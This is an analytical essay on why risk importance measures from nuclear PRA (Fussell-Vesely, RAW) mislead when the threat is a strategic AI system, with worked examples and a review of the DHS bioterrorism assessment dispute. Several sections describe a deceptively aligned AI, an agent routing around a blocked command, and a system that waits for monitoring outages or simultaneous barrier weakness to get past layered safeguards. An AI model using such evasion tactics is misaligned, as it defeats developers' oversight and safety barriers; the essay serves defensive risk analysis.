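# Strategic AI systems and the fixed probabilities behind risk importance rankings

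## What do importance measures hold fixed when one barrier changes?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how likely a complex installation is to have a serious accident and identifying which parts contribute most to that likelihood. It comes from the nuclear and aerospace industries. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes the Reactor Safety Study, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1975, as the first large-scale attempt to use fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. Researchers have since begun to apply these tools to advanced AI systems, with AI safety techniques taking the place of pumps and valves in the analysis. This creates a new problem because an AI system that pursues a hidden aim, unlike a pump or valve, might change its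 behaviour when someone strengthens a safeguard.

### The parts of a risk model

An event tree starts from an initiating event that disturbs normal operation, such as a burst pipe or a loss of power. It branches at each step according to whether a safety system works or fails, and every path ends in either a safe shutdown or some degree of damage. A fault tree starts from an undesired outcome, the top event, and traces its possible causes back to basic events, the smallest failures to which the model gives their own probabilities ("pump A fails to start"). Logic gates connect the levels. Under an AND gate, all the lower events must occur, while under an OR gate, any one of them is enough. The headings across an event tree are the systems that a plant needs after a disturbance, and according to the NRC's glossary entry *Top event*, each heading is the starting point of a fault tree.

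The analyst extracts the minimal cut sets from the fault tree. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed. If two pumps back each other up, both must fail, so their two failures together form a minimal cut set. If the parts fail independently, the probability of a cut set is the product of the probabilities of its events. When these probabilities are small, the sum over all the cut sets closely approximates the probability of the top event. We call this sum the risk, R.

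Some of the basic events are failures of barriers. A barrier is a safeguard that must fail, or that an attacker must defeat, before harm can follow. A plant has many barriers and a limited budget, so its managers want to know which barriers matter most, and importance measures are the standard way to find out.

### Three ratios from one straight line

Take one barrier and write q for its failure probability. Every minimal cut set either contains the failure of this barrier or does not. The ones that do all have q as a factor, so together they contribute q times some number a. The others contribute a number b, in which q does not appear. Hence

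R = a·q + b

Laitonen and Niemelä use this form to define the common measures in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*. The number a, which engineers call the Birnbaum importance, is roughly the probability that enough else has gone wrong for this barrier's failure to cause the accident. The number b is the risk that would remain if this barrier never failed.

Risk achievement worth (RAW) is the risk with the barrier assumed failed, divided by the present risk. Setting q to 1 gives

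RAW = (a + b) / R

Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) is the share of the present risk that runs through combinations containing the basic event:

FV = a·q / R

Risk reduction worth is the present risk divided by the risk with a perfect barrier, for which q is 0:

Risk reduction worth = R / b

Because a·q = R − b, risk reduction worth equals 1/(1 − FV). An FV of 0.5 always corresponds to a risk reduction worth of 2, and the two measures rank barriers in the same order.

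RAW ranks the barriers differently because it measures the effect of losing a barrier, while FV and risk reduction worth measure the effect of improving one. In *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) offered risk reduction worth as a guide to which features to improve, and RAW as a guide to which features most need reliability assurance and maintenance. FV is the natural measure for deciding how to spend money on better safeguards, because it also gives the value of a partial improvement. If q is cut by some fraction, the risk falls by that fraction of FV, so halving the failure probability of a barrier with an FV of 0.6 removes 30 percent of the risk.

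*Importance Measures from Complex Reliability Simulations* (Borgonovo and Smith, 2025) gives an example in which RAW and FV rank the same parts differently. Two parallel lines each contain a pump, with a failure probability of 0.069, and a valve, with a failure probability of 0.047. All four parts have a RAW of 8.84, because the failure of either part disables its line. But FV is 0.61 for the pumps and 0.41 for the valves, because pumps fail more often.

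### Two pumps and a valve

The example from here on is a simpler system, a cooling line with two redundant pumps, either of which is sufficient. Pump A fails with probability 0.01 and pump B with probability 0.02. Both send water through a single valve, which fails with probability 0.0001. The two minimal cut sets are the failure of both pumps, with probability 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, and the failure of the valve, with probability 0.0001, so R is about 0.0003.

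For pump A, a is 0.02, the chance that pump B is also out, and b is 0.0001, the valve's contribution. RAW is 0.0201/0.0003, or about 67, and FV is 0.0002/0.0003, or about 0.67. For the valve, a is 1, because nothing backs it up, and b is 0.0002.

| Part | q | a | b | FV | Risk reduction worth | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.67 | 3 | 67 |
| Pump B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.67 | 3 | 34 |
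| Valve | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.33 | 1.5 | about 3,300 |

An engineer who can improve only one part should use FV and choose a pump. Halving either pump's failure probability reduces R from 0.0003 to 0.0002, while halving the valve's reduces it only to 0.00025. To decide which part it is most important to keep in service, the engineer should use RAW and choose the valve. The pumps have the same FV because they are in the same cut set, which is also why the three FV values add up to more than 1. Pump A has twice the RAW of pump B because losing A leaves the line dependent on the worse pump.

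Nuclear operators sort real components in this way. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the NRC's chairman, cites applications that class a component as "high" if its FV exceeds 0.005 and its RAW exceeds 2, or if its FV exceeds 0.1, or if its RAW exceeds 100. All three parts of the cooling line would qualify. The committee found such thresholds somewhat arbitrary and warned that a group of components can matter even when no single member does. It preferred to calculate directly how each option changes the frequency of core damage, and saw a role for importance measures where that calculation is difficult. An importance measure is a shortcut that avoids recalculating the whole risk, and it works only if everything outside the changed part stays the same.

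### The constancy assumption

Each of the formulas above changes q and holds a and b constant. But a and b contain all the other probabilities in the model, so each formula rests on the assumption that none of them changes when q does. A fixed-probability ranking is an ordering of barriers or projects that an analyst computes by changing one probability and holding all the others constant.

The technical literature states this assumption openly. In their teaching slides *Importance of Basic Events*, Haugen and Rausand write that when differentiating the risk with respect to one probability, "we assume that all the other basic event probabilities are constant." In *Composite Multilinearity, Epistemic Uncertainty and Risk Achievement Worth*, Borgonovo and Smith write that the traditional definition of RAW keeps every basic event probability at its nominal value. They note that standard software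 often sets one probability to 1 and leaves the rest unchanged.

They add that the software's procedure requires failures to be independent. If both pumps draw on one power supply, learning that pump A has failed makes it more likely that pump B has failed too, and the analyst has to replace pump B's nominal probability with a conditional one. This correction for common-cause failure deals with breakdowns that tend to occur together in the plant as it stands. Conditioning on a failure does not capture a probability that changes because someone has upgraded a different part.

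With machinery, one can mostly assume that changing one part leaves the failure probabilities of the others unchanged. Laitonen and Niemelä work through a line consisting of one pump, one valve and a length of pipe, which fails with a probability of about 0.01. Adding a second pump and valve in parallel lowers that probability to about 0.00002. The FV of the pipe rises from about 0.001 to 0.47 and its RAW from 99 to about 47,000, although the pipe's own failure probability is still 0.00001. Importance values therefore do change after an upgrade, sometimes greatly, and a careful analyst recomputes them. The analyst can reuse the old data for the untouched parts because their failure probabilities are the same as before.

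Importance measures hold the other probabilities fixed for a physical reason. Whether pump B starts depends on its bearings, load and upkeep, and a new motor in pump A usually changes none of them. Strengthening a reactor also doesn't change the probability of a natural initiating event such as an earthquake. Nuclear risk models include people mainly as operators and maintenance crews who make mistakes. The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) defines human error as action or inaction beyond some limit of acceptability, "excluding malevolent behavior." That definition leaves out saboteurs, for whom constant probabilities would be hardest to defend.

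### How alignment techniques became barriers

Alignment research tries to keep AI systems from causing harm, especially harm that comes from pursuing aims their developers did not intend. One widely used technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a system on people's judgments of its outputs. The mathematics of fault trees allows an analyst to enter such a technique as a barrier with a failure probability, and several authors have taken steps toward doing so.

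*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents an early fault tree in which a catastrophe requires six conditions to hold together. Two of these, the failure of containment and the failure of human attempts to make the AI's goals safe, amount to barrier failures. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they thought many of the parameters were too uncertain, but they intended the tree as a foundation to which others might add numbers.

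*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies an engineering method to AI more literally. The method, failure mode and effects analysis, examines a system component by component, and an extension of it ranks failure modes by severity and probability. In the paper's illustration, the component is the AI system's alignment mechanism and the failure mode is "Deceptive alignment occurs." Its severity is catastrophic and its probability is low but not zero, and the resulting score justifies heavy investment in mitigation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists, among promising lines of work on loss of control, trying to quantify how likely each of the most promising control strategies is to succeed, which is the kind of estimate used to calculate an importance ranking.

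Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, treat alignment techniques as layers of defence in depth. A single technique that fails with probability 0.01 leaves a risk of 0.01. Ten techniques that each fail independently with probability 0.1 leave a risk of one in ten billion, if harm requires all ten to fail. Dung and Mai do not compute importance measures, but in their example q is 0.1 and b is 0 for each layer, which gives an FV of 1 and a RAW of 10. Halving the failure probability of any one layer therefore halves the total risk. Dung and Mai base their advice on research priorities on correlation instead. If the ten failures are perfectly correlated, the risk is back at 0.1, so they argue that research should often favour techniques that fail under different conditions from the rest, even over techniques that fail less often.

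Others have doubted that these tools suit AI at all. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) warns that fault trees may be too simple for catastrophic risks, which involve complex, non-binary interactions between events. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical PRA requires analysts to identify failure modes in advance, which makes it a poor fit for opaque systems in open-ended environments. A fuller and finer tree would in principle answer these serious practical objections, but the problem of constant probabilities would remain even if the tree were complete and every number in it were correct today.

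### Strategic systems and the objection

That trouble arises with strategic systems. A strategic system behaves as if it chooses actions in view of its aims and the defences it faces. It need not be conscious or have human-like intentions. A burglar who finds the door locked and tries the windows is strategic in this sense. So is an AI agent that finds one command blocked and reaches the same result through another, even if it is only trying to finish the task its user set. A deceptively aligned AI would be too, since it would pretend to share human goals while people could still stop it and act on its own goals afterwards. Dung and Mai describe such an AI as a hypothesis with some tentative evidence behind it. A model that misreads one instruction in a thousand, whatever safeguards surround it, is not strategic, and a fixed probability may work about as well for its errors as it does for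 a pump.

A route is one way to cause the harm, together with the barriers along it. When developers strengthen a barrier on one route, q falls to q′, and fixed-probability rankings assume that a and b stay the same. But a and b include the chances that the system attempts harm by this route or by another. In a strategic system those chances depend on the defences, so a and b may change to a′ and b′. The real benefit of the upgrade is (a·q + b) − (a′·q′ + b′), while the ranking uses a·(q − q′). If the system turns to a weaker route, b rises and the upgrade achieves less than its FV implies, perhaps nothing. If the stronger barrier leaves no route worth trying, the attempts stop and the upgrade achieves more. The error can differ in size and direction between barriers, so the ranking's order can be wrong as well as its numbers.

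## What happens to the ranking when the system can choose its route?

The size and direction of the error depend on how the system responds to the defences against it. An invented example shows most of the possibilities. An AI system with a hidden aim can cause the same harm by route A, B or C, each with one barrier. Barrier A fails with probability 0.20, B with 0.12 and C with 0.05. To begin with, the system makes one attempt, so the risk R is the probability that the attempt succeeds. Real barriers would have to be far better than these, but large failure probabilities make the arithmetic easier to follow.

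### The ranking with fixed weights

A conventional risk model needs one more set of numbers, the probability that the attempt comes by each route. Call these the route weights. Suppose an assessor, perhaps after asking experts, settles on 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. The risk is then a weighted average of the three failure probabilities:

R = 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.161

Each route works like a cut set whose two basic events are the system choosing that route and the route's barrier failing. Barrier A has a = 0.6 and b = 0.041, and the usual formulas for FV and RAW apply.

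| Barrier | Failure probability | Route weight | Contribution to R | FV | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.120 | 0.75 | 4.0 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.3 | 0.036 | 0.22 | 2.6 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 1.6 |

A ranks first on both measures, B second and C a distant third. If developers cut the failure probability of barrier A to 0.02, R falls by 67 percent to 0.053. Doing the same for B alone reduces R by 19 percent. Doing both reduces it by 86 percent, the sum of the separate reductions, because with fixed weights the value of one upgrade never depends on another. Barrier C hardly seems worth attention, since even making it perfect would remove only 3 percent of the risk.

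### The ranking under best response

Now let the system choose. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, set out the standard game-theoretic treatment, in which the defender moves first and the attacker, having seen the defence, picks whatever attack has the highest expected value for it. This response model is called best response. In the example the system takes route A, where its chance is best, and the risk is the largest of the three failure probabilities instead of their average:

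R = max(0.20, 0.12, 0.05) = 0.20

Now suppose one barrier fails completely. Whichever barrier it is, the system will go through the gap and succeed with certainty. R becomes 1, so every barrier has a RAW of 1/0.20, or 5, and RAW no longer ranks them. The assessor had given barrier C a RAW of only 1.6 by assuming that the system would try route C one time in ten. That assumption might be reasonable while barrier C is the strongest of the three, but not once it has failed.

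FV fails in a different way. All of the present risk runs through route A, so FV is 1 for barrier A and 0 for the other two. With fixed probabilities, an FV of 1 means perfecting the barrier would leave no risk. Here, perfecting barrier A would leave a risk of 0.12, because the system would turn to route B. This shift of attempts from a strengthened route to other routes is called displacement. R is no longer a linear function of barrier A's failure probability, q. It equals q when q is above 0.12 and stays at 0.12 when q is lower.

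Cutting barrier A to 0.02 therefore reduces the risk by 40 percent, not 67. Cutting barrier B alone doesn't reduce the risk, because the system wasn't using route B. But once A has been cut, cutting B removes a further 35 percent of the original risk, which brings R down to 0.05, a total reduction of 75 percent. No single importance value for B can represent both effects. Once A and B are both at 0.02, all the remaining risk runs through barrier C, which had an FV of 0.03 in the assessor's table.

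Such changes also affect how a defender should split a protection budget. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) found in *Nature plays with dice* that if the threat is random, resources should go to the sites where they have the most impact, but if it is strategic, they should be spread to protect the most vulnerable sites.

Eisenberg and Alderson (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems*, show a similar reversal in a made-up power grid. The grid can suffer a blackout of 15 megawatt-hours with probability 0.10, one of 20 megawatt-hours with probability 0.05, or one of 1,000 megawatt-hours with probability 0.001. The operator can eliminate only one of them. Eliminating the frequent small blackout reduces expected lost energy the most, from 3.5 to 2 megawatt-hours. An operator who fears an adversary looks at the worst blackout still possible,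 and should eliminate the rare large one, which reduces the worst loss from 1,000 megawatt-hours to 20. A third reasonable measure is the probability of losing 20 megawatt-hours or more, which is lowest if the operator eliminates the middle one. Eisenberg and Alderson use the maximum damage and the three-route example uses the maximum chance of success, but in both cases replacing a sum with a maximum changes which improvement is best.

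### Why the error has a direction

In the example, fixed weights overstated the value of upgrading barrier A and understated the harm of losing barrier C. Fixed weights always cause these errors under certain assumptions, and the proof is short.

Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the success probabilities of the routes, and w₁, w₂ and so on the route weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. Write M(s) for the largest of the success probabilities, which is the risk under best response. Suppose that the weights sit on the best route before anything changes, so that the assessor's figure for the present risk is correct:

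w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … = M(s)

Then developers change one or more barriers, and the success probabilities become s₁′, s₂′ and so on. With the old weights, the assessor predicts a new risk of w₁s₁′ + w₂s₂′ + …. The true new risk is M(s′). A weighted average can't exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it, so

w₁s₁′ + w₂s₂′ + … ≤ M(s′)

The predicted risk and the actual risk both start at M(s). After any combination of changes to the barriers, and for any number of routes, the predicted risk is at or below the actual risk. An assessor who uses fixed weights therefore overstates the gain from strengthening barriers and understates the harm from removing one, or at best estimates the change correctly.

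For instance, an assessor who puts all the weight on route A predicts that cutting barrier A to 0.02 will remove 90 percent of the risk, but it removes only 40 percent. The assessor also predicts that removing barrier C will change nothing, because nobody uses route C, but removing it multiplies the risk by five.

The weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 do not satisfy the condition on the starting weights for a best responder. They give a present risk of 0.161 instead of the true 0.20, so the assessor is wrong before anyone changes a barrier. This error can partly cancel the error from keeping the weights fixed. When developers cut both A and B, the assessor expects R to fall by 0.138, from 0.161 to 0.023, while it actually falls by 0.15, from 0.20 to 0.05. Fixed weights therefore understate the gain in absolute terms here, although they still overstate it as a percentage.

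The inequality applies to an assessor who has correctly measured the system's present behaviour, perhaps from a long record of attempts, and assumes it will continue. More data of that sort would not help, because the record only shows which routes the system takes under the present defences.

### What the proof assumes about the system

One assumption is that the attacker's gain is the defender's loss, so the best route for the system is also the worst for everyone else. A stronger barrier may then be useless, but it can't do harm. However, an AI system's hidden aim need not match the damage it causes. Suppose the system values success equally on either route, but success by route B does three times as much damage as success by route A. Expected damage is 0.20 while the system uses A. After developers cut the chance of getting past barrier A to 0.02, the system moves to B and expected damage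 rises to 0.12 × 3, or 0.36. If success by route B did only a tenth as much damage as success by route A, the same upgrade would reduce expected damage to 0.012. Fixed weights on route A would predict 0.02 in both cases, so without the assumption they can either underestimate or overestimate the damage.

The other assumption is that the system knows the probabilities. A system that wrongly believed barrier B was the weakest would take route B and succeed with probability 0.12. Lowering barrier A's failure probability would then achieve nothing unless the system first corrected its mistake. Rios and Rios Insua criticise a stronger assumption, common in game theory, that both sides know each other's aims, beliefs and options. They call it unrealistic for counterterrorism, where each side tries to conceal these.

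It may also know more than the odds. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, stress that attackers can research their options before they commit to one, so that the probability of each attack depends on what the attacker is able to find out. Suppose the system can discover, without being noticed, whether each barrier would hold on a given occasion, and that the barriers fail independently. It then succeeds whenever at least one of them would fail:

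R = 1 − 0.80 × 0.88 × 0.95 = 0.33

This is well above the 0.20 the system could achieve if it knew only the odds. Cutting barrier A to 0.02 now removes 45 percent of the risk, and cutting barrier B alone removes 23 percent instead of nothing, since the system sometimes finds B open when A is shut. To predict the effect of an upgrade, an assessor therefore needs some idea of what the system can observe as well as its goal.

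The weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 might describe the assessor's own uncertainty about which route is best for a system that is certain to take its best route, rather than any randomness in the system's choice. This reading is sensible, and it is close to adversarial risk analysis, the method that Rios and Rios Insua propose. In that method, the defender assigns probabilities to the attacker's aims and beliefs, works out the best attack for each possibility, and so gets a probability for each attack. But the defender has to repeat the calculation for every defence being considered. The resulting weights are conditional on the defence, so they too change when a barrier changes.

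### Systems that choose imperfectly

Best response is an extreme case. Real attackers make mistakes, and an AI system might too. A common way to model this is quantal response, in which better options are more likely to be chosen but worse ones still have some chance. Yang, Ordonez and Tambe (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games*, use it to plan patrols against human attackers, and one of their algorithms went into a system that the US Coast Guard used in the port of Boston. In the three-route example the rule makes the weight of each route proportional to exp(λs), where s is the route's success probability and λ measures how sharply the system responds to differences:

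wᵢ = exp(λsᵢ) / (exp(λs₁) + exp(λs₂) + exp(λs₃))

If λ is 0, the system picks each route a third of the time whatever the defences. As λ grows, the choice approaches best response. At λ = 10, the system is exp(0.8), or about 2.2, times as likely to choose route A as route B, because A's success probability is 0.08 higher.

With λ = 10, the starting weights are 0.60, 0.27 and 0.13, close to those of the original assessor, and R is 0.158. An assessor might be unable to tell the two cases apart even after watching a long run of attempts. The difference appears only after an upgrade. When developers cut barrier A to 0.02, its weight falls from 0.60 to 0.20, while B's doubles to 0.54 and C's to 0.27. R falls by 48.5 percent, but it would have fallen by 68 percent if the weights had stayed the same.

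| Change | Fixed weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Quantal response, λ = 10 | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cut to 0.02 | 67% lower | 48.5% lower | 40% lower |
| B cut to 0.02 | 19% lower | 2.5% lower | no change |
| A and B cut to 0.02 | 86% lower | 80% lower | 75% lower |
| C made perfect | 3% lower | 1% higher | no change |

The last row of the table looks like a mistake, but it isn't one. A system that chooses imperfectly wastes some of its attempts on route C, where it usually fails. If developers perfect barrier C, fewer attempts go there and more go to A and B, where the odds are better for the system. The effect of a small change in one success probability, with λ held constant, is

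dR/dsᵢ = wᵢ × [1 + λ(sᵢ − R)]

With fixed weights, the effect would be just wᵢ. The bracket corrects for displacement and is negative for any route whose success probability is more than 1/λ below R. At λ = 10 that threshold is 0.058, and barrier C is just below it at 0.05. Strengthening an already strong barrier can therefore slightly increase the risk.

The bracket is greater than 1 for route A, so the first small improvements to barrier A reduce the risk more than fixed weights imply, because they push attempts away from the system's best route and towards worse ones. Halving barrier A's failure probability, from 0.20 to 0.10, reduces the risk by about 38 percent with either fixed weights or quantal response. Fixed weights overstate the reduction only for deeper cuts, when attempts that leave route A go to routes that have become easier than A. So the proof for best response doesn't apply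 to every imperfect chooser, and a modest upgrade to the weakest barrier may be worth about as much as the standard ranking implies, or slightly more.

RAW is less reassuring because at λ = 10, as under best response, it no longer ranks the three barriers. An open route is so attractive that nearly every attempt takes it, and RAW is about 6.3 for each barrier.

An AI system may not have a single value of λ. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, fitted λ to the play of language models in a bluffing game and got values from 0.53 to 1.11 for the five models with usable data. These values can't be compared with the 10 in the example, because λ depends on the units of the payoffs. If every payoff is ten times as large, the same behaviour gives a λ one tenth the size. They also found that a constant bluffing rate for each language model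 predicted its later choices at least as well as the quantal response models they tried. Rewording the instructions to drop the story around the game raised GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate from 0.08 to about 0.65 on hands where bluffing was most useful, but hardly changed Claude Haiku's.

The same trouble arises with people. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) notes that estimates of λ can differ between games, since people play almost perfectly in some and far from perfectly in others. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* reports that, in experiments on opportunistic crime, plain quantal response predicted behaviour significantly less well than versions that allow for people's distorted view of probabilities. On the other hand, *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several models of choice on games that were not used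 to fit them. For three of the four language models, the best predictor combined noisy choice with a limited number of steps of reasoning about the opponent. The exponential rule is best seen as a convenient way to move between no response and a perfect one, and an analyst should try several values of λ before trusting any result that depends on it.

Developers may be unsure whether a system is strategic. *Hybrid Defensive Resource Allocations in the Face of a Partially Strategic Attacker* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) addresses the equivalent problem in homeland security, where the government faces an attacker who may or may not be strategic. In the three-route example, suppose the system has a 50 percent chance of being a best responder and otherwise keeps to the assessor's weights whatever happens. The present risk is 0.18. Upgrading barrier A lowers it by 52 percent, and upgrading barrier B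 alone lowers it by 8 percent. The two upgrades still rank in the order FV gives, but B's upgrade is worth less than half of what FV implies.

### When stronger defences stop the attempts

So far, the system has always made an attempt, however poor its chances. A failed attempt could leave it worse off, since developers who catch a system misbehaving might retrain it or shut it down. Brown and Cox point out that deterrence plays no role in PRA for safety systems but is important when the risk comes from an attacker. In the patrol games of Yang and colleagues, the attacker gets a reward for hitting an unprotected target and a penalty for hitting a protected one. The three-route example can use the same structure.

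Let success be worth 1 to the system and being caught cost it 0.15, with every failed attempt leading to capture. Doing nothing is worth 0. The expected value of an attempt by a route with success probability s is

s × 1 − (1 − s) × 0.15 = 1.15s − 0.15

This is positive only if s is above 0.15/1.15, or about 0.13. Only route A, at 0.20, meets this condition. A best responder therefore uses route A today, but makes no attempt if developers upgrade barrier A so that this value falls to 0.02. The risk then falls by 100 percent. The assessor's fixed weights gave a reduction of 67 percent, and even putting all the weight on route A would give only 90 percent, so the standard method understates the value of the upgrade. The inequality doesn't apply here because the system's penalty for being caught isn't matched by an equal gain or loss for the defender.

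A much smaller upgrade, lowering barrier A from 0.20 to 0.13, would be enough to deter the system, although an assessor using FV would credit it with only a 26 percent reduction. In a case like this, the most valuable work may be the last small step that takes a barrier below the threshold.

The result depends heavily on the system's penalty for being caught, which developers are unlikely to know precisely. If the penalty is 0.13 instead of 0.15, the threshold drops to 0.115. Route B, at 0.12, is then worth trying once barrier A is strong, and the same upgrade achieves a 40 percent reduction. Complete deterrence gives way to ordinary displacement when the penalty falls below about 0.136.

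Imperfect choice also blurs the threshold. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026), a study of competition between companies that sell access to language models, lets customers walk away by treating abstention as one more option in the exponential rule. If the AI system in the example chooses this way, with λ = 10 and the payoffs above, it makes an attempt on 78 percent of occasions before barrier A is upgraded and on 61 percent afterwards. The risk per occasion falls by 59 percent. Frozen weights would have given 70 percent, so they again overstate the reduction. Full deterrence requires a system that reliably declines bad bets, which might be true of a very capable system but not of a clumsy one.

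### Why abstaining may only be waiting

A system that makes no attempt today may be deterred, may be waiting for a better opportunity, or may have no harmful aim. Developers would see the same thing in all three cases.

With the original barriers and the cost of 0.15, an attempt by route A has an expected value to the system of 0.08. If an occasion arose when one route had a 0.40 probability of success, perhaps because a monitoring tool was down, an attempt then would be worth 0.31. If failing today would end the system's chances, the system does better to wait as long as it thinks the probability of such an occasion is above about one in four. It would then make no attempt yet, even though route A is already worth trying. Cutting barrier A's failure probability would not change this behaviour, and it would not reduce the risk if the opportunity the system is waiting for lies on another route.

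Brown and Cox describe an attacker of this kind, who attacks only when the probability of success on that day is at least p. A more patient attacker sets p closer to 1. The probability that an attack succeeds, given that it happens, therefore depends on p as well as on the defences. An assessor who estimates that probability without knowing p leaves out part of what determines it.

Timing is especially important when several barriers stand in the same route. Take a new route with two barriers, both of which must fail. Each barrier fails with probability 0.02 on nine days in ten and with probability 0.40 on the tenth, and the weak days of one barrier have nothing to do with those of the other. The average failure probability of each barrier is

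0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.058

Because the barriers are independent, the assessor multiplies the averages and gets 0.058 × 0.058, or 0.0034. This is correct for an attempt on a random day. A system that can tell when the barriers are weak, and waits until both are, succeeds with probability 0.40 × 0.40, or 0.16, nearly 48 times the assessor's figure. Both barriers are weak on one day in a hundred, so the wait averages about 100 days. A system that could observe only one barrier would succeed with probability 0.40 × 0.058, or 0.023, about seven times the assessor's figure.

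The system connects the two barriers' failures by choosing a day on which both happen to be weak. The assessor's data are sound, and a test for correlation between the barriers would find none, because they share no power supply or other common cause of failure. This is a problem for Dung and Mai's calculation with ten independent layers if the layers' failure rates are averages over good and bad days. The product of those rates is then correct only for a system that doesn't choose when to act.

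The possible upgrades also change places. Suppose developers can improve just one of the two barriers, in one of three ways.

| Upgrade to one barrier | Attempt on a random day | Attempt when both barriers are weak |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary days: 0.02 cut to 0.01 | 16% lower | no change |
| Weak days: 0.40 cut to 0.20 | 34% lower | 50% lower |
| Weak days half as frequent | 33% lower | no change, but the average wait doubles to 200 days |

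If the system makes its attempt on a random day, making weak days rarer is almost as good as making them less bad. If it can wait indefinitely for a weak day, making them rarer only delays the attempt. Making them rarer helps more when the system has limited time, for example because developers will replace it after a year. The upgrade lowers the chance that both barriers are weak on at least one day of that year from 97 percent to 84 percent, which reduces the probability of a successful attempt by about 14 percent.

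## What did the dispute over terrorism risk assessment show?

Security analysts faced the same problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the US government began to rank terrorist threats with methods from reactor safety. The dispute that followed lasted until about 2011. Some of it concerned errors in one computer model, but the main question was whether an analyst can sensibly assign a probability to what an intelligent opponent will choose.

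### Terrorists as random events

A 2004 presidential directive called for regular assessments to guide US spending on biodefence, including research. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006 and cited the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reactor studies as the basis for its method. At the department's request, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the assessment. The review's chapter *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* (National Academies, 2008) describes how the model worked.

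The assessment covered 28 biological agents. DHS modelled an attack as an event tree with 17 stages, including the choice of target, the choice of agent and the moment of detection. The authorities had a chance to detect or intercept the attack at five stages, and the terrorists determined the outcomes of the other twelve. The model treated all 17 as random events with probabilities supplied by experts, much as a reactor analyst treats a pump that may fail to start.

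To get a figure for one agent, the computer assumed that terrorists had chosen it, drew a value for each remaining probability from the range that the experts thought plausible, and calculated the expected deaths. It did this 500 times. DHS then weighted each agent's result by the probability that terrorists would choose that agent, and divided by the total for all 28. If w is the probability that terrorists choose an agent and c is the expected number of deaths if they do, then

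share of agent i = wᵢcᵢ / (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₂₈c₂₈)

This is the Fussell-Vesely importance of the event that terrorists choose agent i, with expected deaths in place of the probability of an accident. The main product of the assessment was therefore a fixed-probability ranking. DHS also ranked the agents for medical countermeasure development. It based this ranking on the present risk from each agent and how well existing countermeasures worked, and left out how close researchers were to a breakthrough.

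The experts' view of what terrorists prefer could strongly affect such a ranking. Three of the 28 agents together accounted for about 80 percent of the selection probability. The committee wanted DHS to show these probabilities beside the results, so readers could judge whether an agent ranked high because it was dangerous or because the experts expected terrorists to choose it.

### The committee's objection

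The committee's main complaint was about the stages that terrorists control. In an event tree, a probability distribution determines every outcome, whereas in a decision tree some outcomes are choices that the attacker or the defender makes to achieve an aim. Richard Denning of the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation that worked on the assessment, had used the two terms interchangeably in a presentation to the committee, but the committee insisted that the difference was fundamental.

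It gave a simple test. Suppose experts had put the chance that terrorists would choose an agent at 2 percent, and scientists then discovered that the agent was ten times as deadly as everyone had believed. In the model, the agent's contribution to the risk would rise tenfold, but the chance of selection would stay at 2 percent. A terrorist who wanted to kill as many people as possible would presumably be more likely to choose the agent after learning of the discovery.

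The same objection applies to defences. The committee wrote that fixed probabilities are inappropriate when terrorists can observe what the United States has done and react. It argued that for decisions this complex, the probabilities of an adversary's actions "should be the outputs of analysis, not required input parameters." It recommended that DHS use expert judgment together with models in which terrorists observe American preparations and pursue their own objectives as fully as they can. This approach would measure how well the defences hold up against hypothetical attacks by opponents trying to beat them, without requiring anyone to predict what terrorists will do. The committee acknowledged that the resulting risk estimate would be conservative.

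The committee also objected to dividing each agent's expected deaths by the total. Suppose the country installed cheap detectors that cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third. Each agent's share would stay the same, so the published results would not change. DHS (2008) replied that officials at the White House had asked for relative risk and that removing the division would take "a 'push of a button'". That is a fair answer to a complaint about presentation, but a manager still can't use shares of the present risk to work out how much a particular investment would achieve.

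One argument was over the model's formula for the expected number of repeat attacks, which DHS had gotten wrong. If each further attack has a 90 percent chance of evading the authorities, the expected number is 10, but the formula gave 1.25. DHS called this a typographical error and pointed out that it didn't affect the published results, because it cancelled out when risks were converted to shares. DHS added that even the absolute figures would have changed only by a factor of two. Whichever side was right about the size of the error, a ranking of shares stays the same when the danger from every agent is multiplied by the same amount.

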